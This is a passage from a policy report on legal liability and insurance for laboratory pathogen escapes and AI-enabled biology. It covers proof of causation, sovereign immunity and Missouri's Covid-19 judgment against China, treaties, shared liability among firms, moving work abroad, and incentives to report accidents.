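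Anthropic's argument has some merit, but competitors were just as likely to continue when it made the promise. A trigger law would answer the argument about domestic competitors because it would bind every developer in the country. Legislators would still hear the same argument about foreign competitors when the law was about to take effect. The original statute could make repeal less useful by requiring developers to contract with insurers in advance to buy the larger policy if an independent panel certified their models. Repealing the statute would not by itself cancel those contracts.

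## Obstacles to enforcing liability: proof, immunity and borders

A liability claim fails unless the victim can prove what caused the harm, find a court with power over whoever caused it, and collect the money.

### Proving where an outbreak began

More than six years after the first cases of Covid-19, nobody has shown where the virus came from. In June 2025, an advisory group to the World Health Organization said that most of the available evidence pointed to spread from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the records the group had requested. In January 2025, the CIA had said with low confidence that a research origin was more likely, and other US agencies disagreed.

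Civil courts usually ask whether a claimant's explanation is more likely than not to be true. If the evidence suggested a 40% chance that an outbreak came from a laboratory, the victims would recover nothing, but at 60% the laboratory would owe them full damages. A laboratory whose escapes always looked like natural outbreaks would never pay damages, so its insurer would have no reason to include the risk of escapes in the premium.

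Market-share liability deals with part of this problem. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the claimants' mothers had taken DES, a drug for pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters. About 200 companies had made it, and the daughters could not show whose pills their mothers had taken. The California Supreme Court let them claim from the main manufacturers in proportion to each one's share of sales.

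Laboratories do not sell their viruses, so a court would need another way to divide the damages, such as by the amount of virus each one grew. Under that method, Merial would have paid nearly all the damages at Pirbright. The rule also assumes that one of the possible defendants caused the harm. A court could use it to divide the damages from an outbreak among three laboratories, but it would not help if the main alternative explanation was an infected animal.

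A court could instead multiply the harm by the probability that the laboratory caused it. If an outbreak did £100 million of harm and there was a 40% chance that the laboratory caused it, the laboratory would pay £40 million. If courts judged the probabilities well, laboratories would pay for about as much harm as they caused over many outbreaks. But a laboratory near the animals it studied would be a suspect in every natural outbreak in the area, and would have to pay towards some of them.

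Better records would probably help more than a new formula. A licence could require laboratories to deposit the genetic sequence of every strain with an independent body before starting work, and courts could presume that a laboratory that withheld its records was the source. The deposits would also help clear innocent laboratories. They would not settle every case, since the strain in the Pirbright outbreak matched neither organisation's stock exactly. The presumption would also be useless against a defendant that no court could reach. A central charge avoids the problem because it does not require proof of cause.

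### When someone else does the harm

Cotton-Barratt's rule in *Requiring liability insurance for dual-use research with potentially catastrophic consequences* covers only the accidental or deliberate release of a laboratory's own virus. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that legislators might exclude terrorism altogether, which would be narrower still. Broader rules would cover more of the risk:

| Rule | A thief releases a laboratory's virus | An attacker uses its published method | A criminal uses an AI model |
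|---|---|---|---|
| Direct release only | Laboratory pays | Laboratory does not pay | Developer does not pay |
| Negligence | Laboratory pays if its security was careless | Laboratory pays if publishing was careless | Developer pays if its safeguards were careless |
| Strict liability for misuse | Laboratory pays | Laboratory pays if the method contributed | Developer pays |

Even the broadest rule would rarely make a laboratory pay for harm done with a method it published. Suppose a paper raises the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic from 2 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. If the pandemic would do $10 trillion of harm, the paper adds $100 million a year in expected harm. But if an attack happened, the chance that the paper had made the difference would be only one in three, so a court would find that the attack would probably have happened anyway.

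In the US, constitutional protection of free speech is another obstacle. In *Rice v Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. Few virologists could be accused of intending to help criminals. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that unclear liability for misuse could discourage valuable research.

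A broader rule is more practical for an AI model that runs on its developer's own computers, because the developer can see how people use it and cut them off. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* (2026) describes a complaint by British Columbia that OpenAI failed to alert the police to threats made on its platform before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. The complaint concerns what the company did about a particular user, which is easier to judge than whether it should have released the model. But Eastland found that courts have few precedents for dividing responsibility between developers and users.

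Cotton-Barratt's rule therefore seems right for publications, though it leaves out much of the risk. An official charge or a review before publication could cover that remaining risk. The rule would excuse too much if it were applied to AI models that a developer controls.

### Government laboratories

Many of the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens belong to governments, which courts can usually hold liable only to the extent that the government has agreed. The US government accepts liability for ordinary negligence by its employees under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but several limits on that law matter for a laboratory escape:

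- The Supreme Court held in *Laird v Nelms* (1972), a case about damage from a sonic boom, that the act does not allow strict liability.
- The act excludes harm that results from an official's policy choices.
- It excludes injuries suffered in a foreign country, even if the mistake happened in the US.
- It excludes losses caused by a federal quarantine.

A new strict liability law for laboratories would therefore not cover those run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention unless Congress also changed this act. State universities have their own protections. The University of Texas runs a maximum-containment laboratory in Galveston, and Texas law limits what the state pays for all the deaths and injuries in one occurrence to $500,000, a twentieth of the value of one life if a life is valued at $10 million.

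A legislature can waive these protections, which would help victims. A waiver would make a laboratory more careful only if the compensation came from its own budget, because the laboratory's managers lose nothing when the treasury pays. A yearly charge to that budget would probably influence them more than a right to sue.

### Missouri's case against China

In April 2020 the state of Missouri sued nine Chinese defendants, including the national government, the Communist Party, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It alleged that negligence had let the COVID-19 virus escape from the institute, that officials had hidden the outbreak, and that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment. One of its four claims was for an abnormally dangerous activity, which would have meant strict liability.

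None of the defendants came to court, but a US court must still check whether the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act allows it to hear a case against a foreign state. In 2022 the trial judge, Stephen Limbaugh, ruled that the act did not allow this one. In *State of Missouri v. The People's Republic of China* (Stras, 2024), a divided appeals court revived one claim. It held that all nine defendants counted as a foreign state, so Missouri could sue only under one of the act's exceptions.

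One exception covers injuries in the US, but not those that result from policy choices, and the court held that all of Missouri's claims involved such choices. Another covers commercial activity with a direct effect in the US. Stras found the link between the research in Wuhan and Missouri's losses too indirect, because the losses depended on infected people traveling, the virus reaching Missouri, governments issuing stay-at-home orders, and residents following them. The hoarding claim survived because buying up masks is a commercial act that could cause a shortage without anyone else acting.

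At that stage, the court assumed that Missouri's factual allegations were true, including the escape from the institute, so the claims about the research would have failed even if everyone had agreed that the pandemic began with a laboratory leak. A future claimant might do better by identifying a binding safety rule that a laboratory broke, since breaking a rule is not a policy choice. But several US courts also require the wrongful act itself to have taken place in the US.

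Shortly before trial, Missouri changed its hoarding claim to an antitrust claim, which allows triple damages. In his *Memorandum and Judgment* (2025), Limbaugh noted that every defendant had failed to appear, and he awarded the state $24,488,825,457. The law professor William Dodge explains the sum in *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri’s COVID Suit* (2025). The court added $8.04 billion in tax revenue that the state had lost or would lose by 2051 to about $123 million in extra spending on equipment, then tripled the total. Dodge finds the calculation "fanciful" because the judgment does not separate the effects of hoarding from those of the rest of the pandemic.

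Missouri does not appear to have collected any of the judgment. Interest of 3.91% adds nearly $1 billion to the debt each year (Hollingsworth 2025, *Missouri is trying to collect on a $25 billion court judgment*). The Missouri Attorney General's Office has said that it will begin seizing Chinese-owned assets once a federal court certifies that the defendants have been properly notified. But it can take only property that belongs to the defendants, and a foreign government's property is protected unless the government used it for the activity the lawsuit is about. Missouri would have to find, for example, a Chinese government warehouse in the US that had stored hoarded masks.

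The Wuhan institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences have less protection, because they are legally separate from the government. If they do business in the US, a court could seize any property they own there. Yet Missouri left both off the list of defendants it was formally notifying. Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) suggests this was because Missouri had served them with the lawsuit by email, which probably broke an international convention. The same article counts almost 30 US lawsuits against China over Covid-19. Mississippi won a judgment of more than $25 billion, also for hoarding, and faces the same obstacles to collecting it.

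China has begun to respond in court. *China Hires Top U.S. Law Firm* (Wong, 2026) reports that Hubei province, another defendant, hired American lawyers. According to the Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government, Hubei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences asked the court on 31 August to cancel the judgment, arguing that the court had no power to hear the case and had interfered in foreign affairs. Missouri replied that the challenge came too late.

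The city of Wuhan, the institute and the academy have sued Missouri for defamation in a Wuhan court. The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026) reports that the court has accepted the case and that the plaintiffs want about $53 billion. They are no more likely to be paid than Missouri. But Transnational Litigation Blog's *China’s Covid Countersuit* explains that a judgment could make retaliation easier, because Chinese law lets courts reduce a foreign state's immunity if that state gives China less. If Missouri seized Chinese government property, American property in China could be at risk. Experts quoted in Hancock's *China’s lawsuit makes Missouri’s $25 billion COVID judgment even harder to collect* (2025) think the countersuit has reduced Missouri's already remote chances of collecting.

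### Treaties between governments

Congress could remove foreign states' immunity from lawsuits over laboratory escapes, as it did for some acts of terrorism in 2016. Other countries could then do the same to the US, which has many laboratories where an escape could happen. A treaty would be a less hostile way to reach a similar result.

The 1972 Space Liability Convention makes a country pay for damage its spacecraft cause on the ground, whether or not the country was careless. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed C$6 million and the Soviet Union eventually paid half. A similar treaty could make each country liable for escapes from any laboratory on its territory. Governments would then have a reason to supervise private laboratories as well as their own.

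However, a virus may not be as easy to trace to its source as satellite wreckage is to its owner. The treaty would need to give investigators a right to see laboratory records, and the countries with the most to hide would be the least likely to agree. It would also need to cap payments, since no government would accept unlimited liability for a pandemic.

The closest treaty in biology is a 2010 protocol on genetically modified organisms that cross borders. It requires those responsible to deal with damage to biodiversity, but largely leaves compensation to national law. The US has not joined. A treaty limited to small releases, with fixed payments, seems more achievable than one meant to cover the next pandemic.

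### Several companies behind one experiment

A company might use one firm's AI model to design a protein, buy the genetic material from another and pay a third to run the experiment. NTI points out that none of them fully understands the work. The developer understands the model, the researcher understands the project's aims, and the laboratory runs the experiment.

Suppose an accident does $100 million of damage. A court finds the laboratory responsible for 50% of it, the AI developer for 30% and the supplier for 20%, but the laboratory can pay only $5 million. If each is liable only for its own share, the victims receive $55 million. If the victims can claim the whole amount from any of the three, they receive $100 million, and the developer and supplier must cover the $45 million that the laboratory can't pay.

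The second rule gives rich companies a reason to refuse to work with uninsured laboratories. But an AI developer with millions of customers can't inspect them all, and might stop serving biologists instead. If only the laboratory were liable, as only the reactor operator is under nuclear law, insurance would cost less, but the supplier would have less reason to check whether an order contained part of a dangerous virus.

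A reasonable compromise would make the laboratory liable for the whole loss and require it to carry insurance. The laboratory could then recover money from a supplier that had skipped a required check, or from a developer that had failed to provide required safeguards. Victims would not have to wait while the companies argued about their shares. This would work for accidents, but someone planning an attack would be unlikely to buy insurance, so suppliers and developers would need to remain directly liable when their failures helped an attacker.

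NTI also asks which country's courts should decide a case and which insurance policy should pay when the harm crosses borders. The companies can settle these questions among themselves by contract, but their contracts do not bind a victim in another country.

### Moving the work or the money out of reach

A laboratory could avoid the cost of insurance by moving abroad. If it works with a pandemic pathogen, the move might leave everyone worse off. Suppose five laboratories each cause $5 million of expected harm a year. Under a new law, those that stay halve their expected harm, while those that leave for a country with weaker rules double it. The total falls from $25 million to $20 million if one laboratory leaves, but rises to $27.5 million if two do.

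Countries could reduce this danger by acting together. Farquhar and colleagues mention the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials and have agreed not to undercut each other's refusals. Members of a similar group could refuse to host or fund work that another member had rejected for lack of insurance.

Another approach is to demand proof of insurance wherever a laboratory or developer needs something from the country that requires it:

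- **Funding.** A funder can require insurance before the work begins, including from foreign partners. This does not affect laboratories with their own money.
- **Publication.** Journals can reach university scientists in countries with no insurance law. But by the time a paper arrives, the experiment is over, so the condition works only if scientists expect it. Companies and military laboratories may not want to publish at all.
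- **Market access.** A country can require insurance from any AI developer that sells there, wherever it trains its models. Oil tankers already work this way. Under a 1992 convention, a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil needs proof of insurance to enter a member country's ports.

Market access looks the most promising for AI companies, because they need customers in rich countries. Funding suits academic laboratories best. Either way, someone has to check that the certificate is reliable. According to a 2018 NTI paper, safety standards for insurance might need extra requirements in countries with weak legal systems or widespread corruption.

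A company can also stay in the country and move the risk into a subsidiary. If a firm worth $50 billion puts its most dangerous research in a subsidiary with $2 million, victims can usually claim only the $2 million. One commenter on Cotton-Barratt's notes thought rich universities would insure themselves anyway and the main threat came from small institutions set up only to do this kind of work. Cotton-Barratt agreed that rich institutions could often cover their own losses, but doubted that even they could pay the worst claims. An insurance mandate addresses the problem by requiring the subsidiary to hold full cover before it starts work. The law could also make the parent company guarantee the subsidiary's debts.

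Much of the benefit of insurance would be lost if a company owned its insurer. If the insurer lends its premiums back to the company, that money is lost when the company goes bankrupt, which is when victims need it. The law could require such an insurer to keep its money in outside investments and to buy reinsurance from an independent company, which would have its own reason to assess the risk.

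Liability is harder to enforce for openly released AI models. Once people have copied a model, its developer can't withdraw it, and may have no income from it or may no longer exist. A single charge at release would work better than a yearly premium, which the developer could stop paying while the risk continued. If a model added $20 million a year of expected harm for five years, the developer would pay $100 million before publishing it. This charge might be impossible to collect if a foreign or anonymous group released the model. A government could also require cloud companies to refuse to run uninsured models above a certain capability, though people could still run them on their own machines.

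### Why liability can discourage accident reports

Liability can discourage a laboratory from reporting an infection, because the report gives victims evidence and gives the insurer a reason to raise the premium. The insurance contract may add to the problem, since liability policies often forbid customers to admit fault without the insurer's permission. Suppose that reporting a small accident would raise a laboratory's premium by $200,000 a year for five years, and that a hidden accident has a 10% chance of being discovered. The fine for hiding it would have to exceed $10 million for reporting to be cheaper on average.

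Strict liability gives a laboratory less reason to hide an accident, because victims no longer have to prove carelessness. But the laboratory would still have some reason to keep quiet, since reporting the accident could help victims prove where an outbreak began.

Aviation offers a better model for near misses. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and others. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. A similar system for laboratories could keep near-miss reports out of court and override any insurance contract that discouraged reporting. It should not cover a possible release outside the building, which health officials need to know about at once. Victims would also need to keep their right to the laboratory's ordinary records, so that laboratories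 could not use the system to hide evidence.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the law forbid insurers to raise a laboratory's premium after it reports an accident. Insurers could still use anonymous reports to set prices for all laboratories together. If one report raised the industry's expected claims by $300,000 a year and 300 laboratories shared the increase equally, the laboratory that made the report would pay only $1,000 more a year.
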